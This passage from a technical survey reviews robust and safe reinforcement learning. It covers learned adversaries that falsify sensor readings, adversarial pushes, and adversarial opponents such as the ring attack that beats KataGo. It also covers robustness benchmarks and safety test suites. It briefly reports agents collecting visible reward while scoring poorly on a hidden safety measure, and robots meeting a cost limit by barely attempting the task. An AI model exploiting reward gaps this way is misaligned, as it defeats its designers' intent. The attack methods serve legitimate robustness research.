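The attacks in that study relied on shortcuts, such as finding the reading that changed the action most at each moment. An adversary that plans ahead can do more damage. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to falsify the readings, rewarding it for lowering the agent's score. The earlier attacks had cut the score of a standard four-legged "ant" from 5,687 to 268 at worst, so that it hardly moved. The learned adversary cut it to −872 by making the ant walk backwards.

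Agents trained with the smoothness penalty also did worse than in earlier tests. When the same policies faced a different attack, the ant's lowest score fell from 3,412 to 2,511 and a two-legged walker's fell from 3,668 to 2,908.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent against the stronger attack. It alternates between training the adversary with the agent fixed and training the agent with the adversary fixed. While the agent trains, it cannot see the true state, so it faces a partially observable MDP and can benefit from memory. The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which the adversary can report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. An agent without memory repeatedly walked into a trap, although it used no neural network and had learned the undisturbed task perfectly. A policy with memory, computed for that fixed adversary, scored almost as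 well as if there were no attack.

The table below gives the results on four simulated robots. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, then under the most damaging of six types of attack.

| Robot | Standard PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
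| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness. That agent's return still varied a lot between episodes, so the difference of 20 between the last two entries for the walker is not meaningful. The differences for the ant and HalfCheetah are much larger. On the ant, which has 111 sensor readings, ATLA alone helped much less than the penalty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses, an oversensitive network and a policy that relies too much on accurate readings, and say that each method mainly addresses one of them.

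Robustness usually cost some ordinary performance. The penalty alone nearly halved HalfCheetah's undisturbed return, and the combined method reduced it by 13 per cent.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced an even stronger learned attack than ATLA's and used it in the same alternating training scheme. The resulting agents were generally more robust than ATLA's. ATLA's agents did slightly better against the attack they had trained on, but much worse against the new one.

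### What a certificate guarantees

A *certificate* replaces the search with a proof. Suppose an agent scores "up" 2 points higher than its next-best action. If a calculation shows that no permitted change to the image can shrink that lead by more than 1.5 points, the agent is certain to choose "up". If the calculation gives 2.5 instead, a permitted change may or may not be able to make the agent switch actions, because the calculation uses relaxation, an approximation that may overstate the effect of a change but never understates it.

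In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues certified agents for four Atari games against changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel, which is a single step of brightness. When they also used the relaxation in training, they could guarantee every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent of actions in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner.

They also trained a Pong agent with the same penalty but without the relaxation. Both this agent and the certified one won every point under attack, so their attack scores did not distinguish them, but the method could not guarantee any of this agent's actions.

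Most certificates cover actions, not returns. In Pong, every action was guaranteed to stay the same, so the score was too. If even one action might change, the game could reach a position that the calculation did not cover, and the agent might do badly from there. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. A certificate for 1/255 also does not cover a dirty lens or a camera that has slipped, which change many pixels by far more than that.

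### Disturbing forces

An adversary can also apply forces to the robot's body. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that many errors in a simulator act like missing forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, an extra force opposes the robot's motion. An agent that can withstand well-chosen pushes might therefore also withstand errors in the simulator, without the designer having to list them.

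RARL turns this into a game between two players with opposite rewards. The agent follows policy μ and the adversary follows policy ν, and they aim for

max over μ of [ min over ν of J(μ, ν) ]

where J is again the expected return. The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. In the experiments it pushed the hopper's foot, and HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. The algorithm trains the two players in turn, as ATLA later did.

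Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. Even without disturbances, RARL's best policies did better than the best standard ones on two tasks, with returns of 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker. The two methods differed little on the hopper and a simulated swimmer. When the robot's mass or the floor's friction was changed after training, the RARL policies generally kept more of their return. These tests are better evidence for the method than those with a newly trained pushing adversary, because that adversary resembled the one in training.

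Later work found the benefit less dependable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained agents against a single adversary that altered their motor commands, then tested each agent against adversaries from other training runs. Each agent did well against its own adversary but very badly against the others. They compare this to learning to walk east in a wind that always blows from the north: the agent learns to lean north, and a wind from the south knocks it over.

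Training against three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, made the agents robust to these swaps. With altered mass and friction, the hopper's average return was 1,182 after standard training, 1,094 with one adversary and 2,039 with three. The gains on HalfCheetah and the ant were much smaller. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's single adversary may have worked better because the designers chose its points of attack by hand. They say they have no good theoretical explanation for why several adversaries help.

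### When the game does not settle

Alternating training can also make a stable system unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in about the simplest case possible, where the state is one number x and each player's action is a fixed multiple of it. In their example, each step multiplies the state by

2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

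where K is the agent's setting and L the adversary's. The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1, because x then shrinks towards zero. With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63. If the agent waits while the adversary learns, however, L keeps rising. Above about 2.5, the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit.

Starting from a better policy does not by itself prevent instability. At K = −6.6, the system stays stable against the worst-case adversary, but if the agent then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, it moves to a setting that destabilises the system. These calculations used exact gradients, so noisy data cannot explain the failure. The paper's solution is to start from a policy that can withstand any response and let the agent take only one small step each time the adversary has fully adapted. This method is proven to converge to the best robust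 policy, but only for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still treats instability as an open weakness of RARL, along with its lack of any explicit measure of risk.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that RARL uses the wrong kind of game. RARL treats the players as moving simultaneously, but in practice engineers fix the policy before it is tested in the world. They instead use a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. The agent is the leader, so when it updates its policy, it takes into account how the adversary would react to the change.

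They also changed the adversary's goal. An adversary that only wants the agent to fail may create a task that nobody could do, which teaches the agent nothing. Theirs maximises

α · (−agent's return) + (1 − α) · (best possible return in that environment)

Suppose the agent would score 0 on a blocked road, where the best possible score is 0, and 20 in heavy traffic, where the best possible score is 90. A purely hostile adversary (α = 1) blocks the road. An adversary with α = 0.5 chooses heavy traffic, because the agent falls 70 short of the best possible score there.

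This is close to what happened in their motorway test. Within about 20 rounds, the purely hostile adversary learned to block the lane that the agent had to join, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the slip road and crash. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and then move over at once to avoid the other car. The method needs a third agent to estimate the best possible return, and its updates use second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. The motorway and a simulated moon landing are also much smaller problems than driving on a real road.

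### Hostile opponents

In a game or in traffic, an adversary may be able to beat an agent by behaving strangely, without access to the agent's sensors or body. Gleave and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this with simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against each other. They fixed the policy of one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent to defeat it. Xu and colleagues list this as a separate threat model because the adversary controls only the opponent, and the victim sees everything accurately.

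In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, and an adversarial one won 86 per cent after less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had received. The adversarial blocker fell over and lay in an odd position, which made the runner lose its balance without being blocked. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of games, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

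These humanoids were not especially good players, so more skilled ones might not have had the same weakness. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, was a harder test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games while KataGo was searching far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, yet it played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

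Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | What it changed | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | KataGo's developers added hand-built examples of the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Repeated adversarial training | The program and its attackers trained in turn over several rounds | 81% |
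| New architecture | A vision transformer replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches | 78% |

Some defences stopped the original attack, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had therefore learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general danger. The third result also makes it unlikely that the convolutional network alone caused the weakness.

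Vinitsky and colleagues saw the same pattern when they swapped adversaries, and more varied training is again one possible remedy. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained victims against a diverse population of opponents in two simple environments. New adversaries then needed more training to beat these victims, and larger populations gave more protection. Measuring the effort an attacker needs is useful because it avoids treating a failed attack as proof of safety. The paper leaves open whether a population of practical size could protect a program as complex as KataGo.

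### How much an adversary's success matters

Critics object that these adversaries are more hostile than anything in ordinary use, where sensor errors do not coordinate to make a robot walk backwards. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, the standard ant earned a reward of 5,687 when undisturbed and 5,261 under random errors, but −872 under a learned adversary limited to errors of the same maximum size. The score under random errors is the better forecast for an engineer who expects only random noise. Training against the adversary can be criticised as too cautious, as robust MDPs are.

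The objection also applies to disturbing forces. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume a well-chosen set of disturbances, and proposes a method for cases where the adversary could select unrealistically hard conditions. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that an adversary with too much force can make the task impossible. The designer's limit on the adversary therefore has the same role as the uncertainty set in a robust MDP, and is just as difficult to choose.

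Defenders reply that adversaries expose weaknesses that average scores miss. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had high average returns at the end of training, and only the swaps showed how narrow their skill was. Nothing in KataGo's record against strong players suggested that a weak one could beat it. The reply is most convincing for hostile opponents, because people could repeat the ring attack with legal moves, and anyone who gains from a system's failure has a reason to look for such a weakness. An adversary can also try to raise an agent's safety cost instead of lowering its return, which would break a safety limit without necessarily reducing the score.

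The case for adversarial tests of sensors and physics depends on whether a real fault could resemble the attack. A change of 0.001 per pixel that disappears in an 8-bit image is an unlikely fault, and testing with it is mainly a way to learn about neural networks. A steady push from one side is much more likely, since a strong wind or an uneven load could produce it.

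## Simulated tests of robustness to noise, delay and changed physics

An engineer who expects worn motors and delayed signals rather than an attacker can list these faults in advance and measure how much return a policy keeps under each. Early papers on robust reinforcement learning each ran such tests differently. Most used a few standard robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and changed a mass or friction value after training. RARL's designers used five tasks, and the 2020 paper on false observations used nine. Scores from different papers were therefore hard to compare, and a method could look good because its designers had picked a test that suited it. *Robust Gymnasium* warns that one-off test environments can be narrow or overfitted to the algorithm.

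*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) was the first suite built specifically to compare robust methods on the same disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* followed in 2025 and *RobustRLlib* in October 2026.

### How a test is specified

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues define each test by seven entries: where the disturbance enters, which quantity it changes, its mode, its size, how often its value is redrawn, any schedule over time, and the random seed. The mode may be random noise, an adversary, a fixed change, a change that varies during the episode, or a combination. The entry points include observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, as well as delays and changes to the scene. The tests on a simulated one-legged hopper include the following.

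| Source | Disturbance | When the value changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Random error with a standard deviation of 0.10 on every reading | Every step |
| Action | 0.05 added to every motor command | Never |
| Dynamics | Motors weaken to 80 per cent of normal strength | Gradually, over 1,000 steps |
| Dynamics | A push of 60 newtons on the torso for 12 steps | Every 250 steps, in a random direction |
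| Delay | Commands arrive on time or one step (8 milliseconds) late | Every episode |

How often a perturbation changes can matter as much as its size. If a sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and is independent at every step, an agent that averages 100 readings is typically off by 0.01. If the sensor instead reads 0.10 too high for the whole episode, averaging does not reduce the error.

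Researchers also have to state whether the disturbance was present in training. If it appears only in testing, the score measures how well the policy copes with something new. A disturbance present in both tests whether the algorithm can learn despite it, and the policy may have learned to compensate. A frozen policy does not use the reward, so Chen and colleagues corrupt or delay rewards during training and then test the finished policy in normal conditions.

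### Domain randomisation

The most common way to prepare a policy for changed physics is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, and keeps them until the episode ends. The learning algorithm itself does not change. The objective is to

maximise over π the average of J(π, P), with P drawn at random from 𝒫

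where J is the expected return and 𝒫 the range of simulators. A robust MDP has the same form, with a minimum in place of the average.

The first versions of domain randomisation varied the appearance of camera images, and later ones varied the physics. Some now widen the ranges of variation automatically as the policy improves. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes EPOpt as maximising conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst-performing fraction of the simulators. This objective lies between maximising the average return over all the simulators and maximising the return in the worst one.

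Randomising over wider ranges covers more faults but can make the policy too cautious, as with larger uncertainty sets. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important physical quantities first and randomising over the uncertainty that remains.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how wide the randomisation ranges should be. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, first without randomisation and then with four increasingly wide ranges. The algorithms were PPO, which learns from its current policy's trials; SAC, which also reuses older trials; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. Mass varied by up to 15 per cent in the narrowest range and from half to 1.8 times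 its normal value in the widest. They tested the algorithms in one set of environments close to normal and another in which mass differed from normal by 15 to 30 per cent, with similar changes to the other quantities.

All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. The two widest ranges contained every environment in the harder test set but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well although all the harder test environments lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues explain that a wide range makes the learning problem harder and spreads the agent's experience thinly. Based on the ranges they list, only about one in 600 training environments from the widest range has all five physical values within the narrowest range, assuming the simulator draws the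 values independently.

The results come from the best training run for each combination, so they are better evidence of what randomisation can achieve than of what an engineer should expect from a single run.

Training an agent with the disturbance it will face in the test can make it perform worse. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which PPO and SAC agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Agents trained with noisy observations scored lower at every level of test noise than agents trained without noise.

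### The worst environment and the average one

The hardest tests in RRLS vary three physical quantities at once, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The suite runs the frozen policy at every point on an even grid over their ranges. It records both the average score and the lowest, because a high average can hide very low scores in a few environments.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five robots, with ten training runs each. All five methods were built on TD3, so differences between them cannot come from a stronger base algorithm. M2TD3 is the closest to the max-min objective. Its value network takes the physical quantities as an extra input and estimates the return under each setting. An adversary searches for the setting with the lowest estimate, and the policy learns to raise that estimate. In NR-MDP, an adversary blends its own motor commands with the agent's.

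The scores below are averages over the five robots, on a scale where plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Source of variation in training | Worst environment | Average environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random physical values | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Physical values chosen by an adversary | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | Forces applied by an adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
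| NR-MDP | Motor commands altered by an adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 scored highest in the worst environment and domain randomisation scored highest on average, as their objectives would suggest. RARL had a higher worst score than plain TD3 but a lower average. Zouitine and colleagues take this as an example of robust training producing a policy of little practical use. NR-MDP did worse than TD3 on both measures, but it was trained against altered commands, while the test altered bodies and floors.

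The results are firmer for average performance across environments than for performance in the worst environment. Domain randomisation had the highest average on all five robots, and its lead was wide on the ant and HalfCheetah. In the worst environment, M2TD3 was clearly ahead on the ant, at 1.00 against 0.06, but domain randomisation was slightly better on HalfCheetah. On the humanoid, the variation between runs was several times the difference between the methods.

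The choice of ranges also affects the comparison. The hopper's normal torso mass is listed as 3.53, but the test range runs from 0.1 to 3. TD3 therefore trained on a heavier body than any in the test, whereas domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the test range itself.

### Noise during training and noise during testing

RRLS changes only the dynamics. *Robust Gymnasium* has more than sixty tasks, including robot arms, hands, mazes and teams of agents, and it can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, a change to the robot's own body, or a change outside it, such as wind or a second arm that gets in the way. It can occur at every step or only occasionally. Not every task supports every kind of disturbance.

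Wibowo and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15 to HalfCheetah's observations or actions. PPO's return fell as the noise grew, and fell fastest when the noise appeared only in testing. Observation noise reduced the return much more than action noise did at 0.10, and still reduced it more at 0.15. However, the loss from action noise grew more between the two levels, which a test at a single level would not have shown.

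Most of the suite's results for specialised robust algorithms come from tests with disturbances that were also present in training. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, learned to control a simulated ant while gravity swung between one and two times its normal strength and the wind varied. It performed significantly worse than in stable conditions. A robot arm also had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together. RSC, which rewrites past experience to break such misleading correlations, kept steadier rewards during training than ATLA, which was designed for false sensor readings. These experiments compare how well algorithms learn under disturbance, but do not show how the trained policies would perform under disturbances absent from training.

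Some disturbance in training may improve performance in normal conditions. PPO agents trained with noisy rewards scored higher in undisturbed tests than agents trained with accurate rewards, although the gain was smaller at the higher noise level. The single-agent experiments used only three training runs per method, so this result needs to be replicated. In the pole-balancing experiment, by contrast, noise in the observations during training lowered every score.

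The suite can also use a large language model as the adversary. The model receives the ant's current state and reward, and returns a false state within a set limit. PPO's performance fell more under these attacks than under uniform noise from the same range. It also fell more when the attacks came every 100 steps than every 500 steps.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes RRLS and *Robust Gymnasium* as new libraries with limited adoption. Each library's tests compared only a handful of robust algorithms.

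### A larger comparison

*RobustRLlib* contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also enforce a cost limit, and six standard ones. Chen and colleagues tested them under 273 disturbance configurations. They trained each algorithm five times in its usual way, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes per test. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a random policy and 100 to a strong reference policy. For the hopper, ten points equal about 325 units of return.

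Some of the algorithms learn *online*, by acting in a simulator, and others learn *offline*, from a fixed set of about a million recorded steps. An offline algorithm cannot collect new experience under different friction, so its robustness must come from the data or from the way it learns.

RFQI, one of the offline algorithms, applies the worst-case update of a robust MDP to recorded data, with nature free to move a fraction ρ of the probability. Each recorded step shows only one next state, so the algorithm cannot compare the alternatives directly. It uses an equivalent formula that needs only averages over the data. If V is the value of the next state and the lowest possible value is 0, the worst-case average is

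max over η of [ average of min(V, η) − ρη ]

In the earlier total-variation example, the next state was worth 10, 5 or 0, with an average of 6.5. If ρ is 0.3, the best η is 10, which gives 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. Moving 0.3 of the probability from the best state to the worst also gives 3.5.

Other offline algorithms train on generated experience. FWM learns from the records to generate plausible sequences of future states, and trains the policy on them. RAMBO learns a model of the dynamics and then makes it more pessimistic, within limits set by the data.

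The main comparison covered 14 robust and six standard algorithms in 220 configurations, each of which changed one factor, such as gravity, body shape or motor strength. Chen and colleagues grouped the configurations into four levels. For the three walking and running robots, the levels were changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in either direction. The robust algorithms had higher average scores at every level, but both groups' scores fell from the first level to the last, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

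The gap between robust and standard algorithms has to shrink as both approach the score of a random policy, so the smaller lead does not necessarily mean that robust training loses its effect under severe disturbances. If the standard algorithms' scores also halved between the first level and the last, the robust algorithms kept the same proportional lead.

The levels also mean different things for different methods and tasks. Domain randomisation trained the walking robots with changes of up to 10 per cent, so the first level tested it at the edges of its training range and the other three tested it outside that range. For a robot arm that reaches for targets, the first level already cut motor strength to 40 per cent of normal.

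### Stated targets and measured strengths

Designers usually present a robust algorithm as a defence against one kind of disturbance. Chen and colleagues tested these claims on both online and offline algorithms, using 22 separate disturbances of the hopper.

Among the online algorithms, domain randomisation combined with SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and also under delayed actions. The version of ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty did best under false observations, which it targets, and also under disturbed actions. The best offline algorithm depended on the source of the disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's target does not fully predict where it will do best, though both online leaders did best on their targets too. Most of this evidence comes from a single simulated robot, and they note that the rankings depend on the task and the particular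 disturbance.

### Several disturbances at once

Real machines often have several faults at once. Chen and colleagues built two tests that combine faults, based on published work on transferring policies to physical robots. They ran these on the strongest online algorithm, ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, and the strongest offline one, RORL, which trains the policy to act similarly in similar states. Both algorithms fell below half their normal scores, and the combined faults lowered scores more than any single fault did.

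The hopper's combined test used fairly modest changes. The mass of its parts varied between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, its motors between 0.84 and 1.14 times, and its commands arrived one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. It also had lower friction, noisy motors and occasional pushes. Delay alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall. Changed dynamics reduced it by even more.

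In the other test, a robot arm had to push an object to a goal. Changed dynamics again lowered the score most, and moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered it by a quarter. But the masses of the arm's parts ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal, so failure under changed dynamics is less informative here than on the hopper.

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They had further trained it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur.

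The size of a change in the image did not reliably predict how much it harmed performance. The strongest blur altered the image by only 13 per cent. A change in brightness altered it about seven times as much but did almost no harm, probably because edges and shapes stayed visible. The experiment measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether they inserted the battery. It is also weak evidence about robust reinforcement learning, since the model learned the task by imitation.

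For this task, Chen and colleagues compared some of the disturbances with measurements from the physical robot. The robot's delay of 83 milliseconds and its command noise both matched the second of four test levels, so the first level was milder than ordinary use. Few of the other tests have such a reference point, so it is hard to judge whether a 40 per cent change in gravity is a stricter test than necessary.

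### Where the gains come from

A robust algorithm can outscore a standard one either because its robustness technique works or because it was built on a better algorithm. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues compare each robust algorithm with the standard algorithm it was built on and with the average of all six standard algorithms. The table gives the gains in points, with 95 per cent intervals for the comparison with the base algorithm.

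| Kind of robust method | Gain over its own base | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered objective or update | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, altered objective or update | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The three methods that generate futures have the largest gain over the standard average, but roughly three-quarters of that gain comes from IQL, the strong offline algorithm they are all built on. Their gain over IQL itself could be zero. The first column is based on only one to three algorithms of each kind. It leaves out RFQI because the library has no matching standard version, so the contribution of RFQI's worst-case updates is unknown.

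The online gains are more convincing, although they too have other possible explanations. ATLA and its variant trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for plain PPO, so some of their gain may come from longer training. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. The group that trains in a disturbed simulator includes both domain randomisation and RARL, so its average does not separate the effect of random variation from that of an adversary.

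RRLS is better suited to that question because all its methods share one base and one training budget. Its results suggest that varied training data improve the average, and that worst-case optimisation improves the worst case if the adversary controls the same quantities that the test varies. *RobustRLlib* averages its scores over many disturbances, so a method that gives up some return in ordinary conditions to protect against the worst environment would look weak there, even if it fully met the robust MDP objective of maximising worst-case return.

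Worst-case objectives may also be harder to learn. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) studied a robot that plans how to push an object by simulating many candidate movements under randomised physics. Judging each candidate by its worst simulation generally gave the poorest results, which worsened as the number of simulations grew. The paper suggests that most movements in such a task achieve nothing, so the planner needs to identify the few that succeed in at least one simulation, and a worst-case score hides them. That robot planned its movements and did not learn a policy, but results from RRLS hint at a similar difficulty in learning. On the two-legged walker, M2TD3 learned more slowly than TD3 and domain randomisation at first but finished ahead of both at five million steps. RARL's score settled only near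 the end. A benchmark that stops training earlier could therefore rank the same methods differently.

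## Simulated tests of safety constraints

Most safety test suites leave the simulator unchanged and add a second score for constraint violations, because a policy can violate a constraint even in the conditions it trained in. Robustness test suites instead disturb the simulator and measure how much return the policy keeps.

### Small grids with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents an early suite of this kind from DeepMind. Its worlds are at most ten by ten cells, and each is designed around one safety problem. In many of them, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The designers also score the agent with a *performance function*, which captures what they actually want and is hidden from the agent.

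In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, gives a return of 45. Pushing it sideways takes two more steps and gives 43. The performance function subtracts 10 for the trapped box, so the shorter route scores only 35 on performance.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored poorly on the performance function in the worlds where it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm can pursue a goal that its reward leaves out. They conceded that the test might look unfair, but argued that incomplete rewards are likely in real applications where safety matters.

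Another simulated world is more like the test suites that followed. In it, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. It should stay out of the water from the first step of learning as well as afterwards.

The designers chose grids because they make the learning problem easy and leave few other explanations for a failure. They reasoned that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a grid is unlikely to behave safely anywhere more complicated. Safe behaviour in a grid, however, does not show that an algorithm will be safe in more complicated environments. Researchers still use these worlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents on five of them, giving each agent the layout and the rules of movement but no hint of what makes an action dangerous.

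### One task in Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) replaced the grids with simulated robots that move continuously. Its 18 environments are built from three robots and three tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explained the motive in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expected some things, such as how people interact with AI, to prove too hard to simulate, so more agents would have to train in the real world, where their mistakes do harm.

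In PointGoal1, a typical task, a small robot drives around a flat area scattered with circular *hazards*, and simulated lidar shows it where the goal and the hazards are. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses reward for moving away. When it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere while the hazards stay in place. The episode ends after 1,000 steps.

Each step inside a hazard normally adds a cost of 1. The hazards are only marked areas, so they do not slow the robot down, and the shortest route often runs through one. The usual cost limit is an average of 25 per episode, or 2.5 per cent of the steps. If crossing a hazard takes five steps, that allows an average of five crossings per episode.

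The designers preferred setting a cost limit to adding a penalty to the reward. OpenAI argued, in a passage quoted by the trade site Packt Hub, that with a constraint "we pick outcomes" and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. Ray and colleagues therefore proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

### A simple multiplier against CPO

OpenAI also released code for several constrained algorithms. Two add a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight on cost, to a standard algorithm, either PPO or the older TRPO. Another, CPO, tries to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update.

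In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's code with SafePO, a library of their own implementations of the same algorithms, on four navigation tasks. Each cell below gives the return as a fraction of plain PPO's, then the cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, so a cost value above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | PPO with multiplier (OpenAI) | TRPO with multiplier (OpenAI) | CPO (OpenAI) | CPO (SafePO) |
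|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| PointButton1 | 0.17 / 0.96 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.12 / 1.61 |
| CarButton1 | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 3.65 | 0.08 / 1.75 |

With OpenAI's code, the multiplier methods met the limit or came within 4 per cent of it, while CPO incurred two to nearly four times the permitted cost. This was surprising because CPO, unlike a plain multiplier, has a theoretical bound on cost. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, since Joshua Achiam worked on both CPO and Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues point instead to the approximations in CPO's practical version.

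Some of the gap came from the code. CPO's cost was lower in SafePO than in OpenAI's code on all four tasks, though still above the limit. On PointGoal1, the cost of PPO with a multiplier rose from 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's code to 1.50 times in SafePO. PPO with a multiplier therefore looks safer than CPO on that task in OpenAI's code but less safe in SafePO.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on an interface to the MuJoCo simulator that has had no updates since 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which all the later studies in this section use.

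Its navigation tasks include driving to goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box and circling at speed between boundaries. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged ant, and they may encounter hazards, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The velocity tasks reward standard MuJoCo robots for running fast but add a cost when they exceed a speed limit. Other tasks involve several agents or camera images. In one, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball while a finger joint that can bend 20 degrees either way must stay within 10 degrees.

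Ji and colleagues found that the velocity tasks were fairly easy. Plain PPO does not account for the speed limit, and its ant averaged a cost of about 960 per episode. Across six robots, adding a multiplier cut PPO's cost by 98 per cent and its return by 45 per cent. Every safe algorithm met the cost limit on average over the six, although TRPO with a multiplier had 2.4 times the permitted cost on the humanoid.

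Navigation was much harder. In the published results, PPO with a multiplier met the limit on 14 of 20 tasks and CPO on 8. On seven of those 14 tasks, however, the return of PPO with a multiplier was less than 15 per cent of plain PPO's, and on CarButton1 it was 1 per cent. A robot can meet the limit by hardly attempting the task, so meeting it means little unless the return is also reported.

Plain PPO is also an imperfect baseline for return. On PointPush1, one safe algorithm achieved 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the limit, so PPO had presumably not learned to push the box very well.

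### Libraries and recorded data

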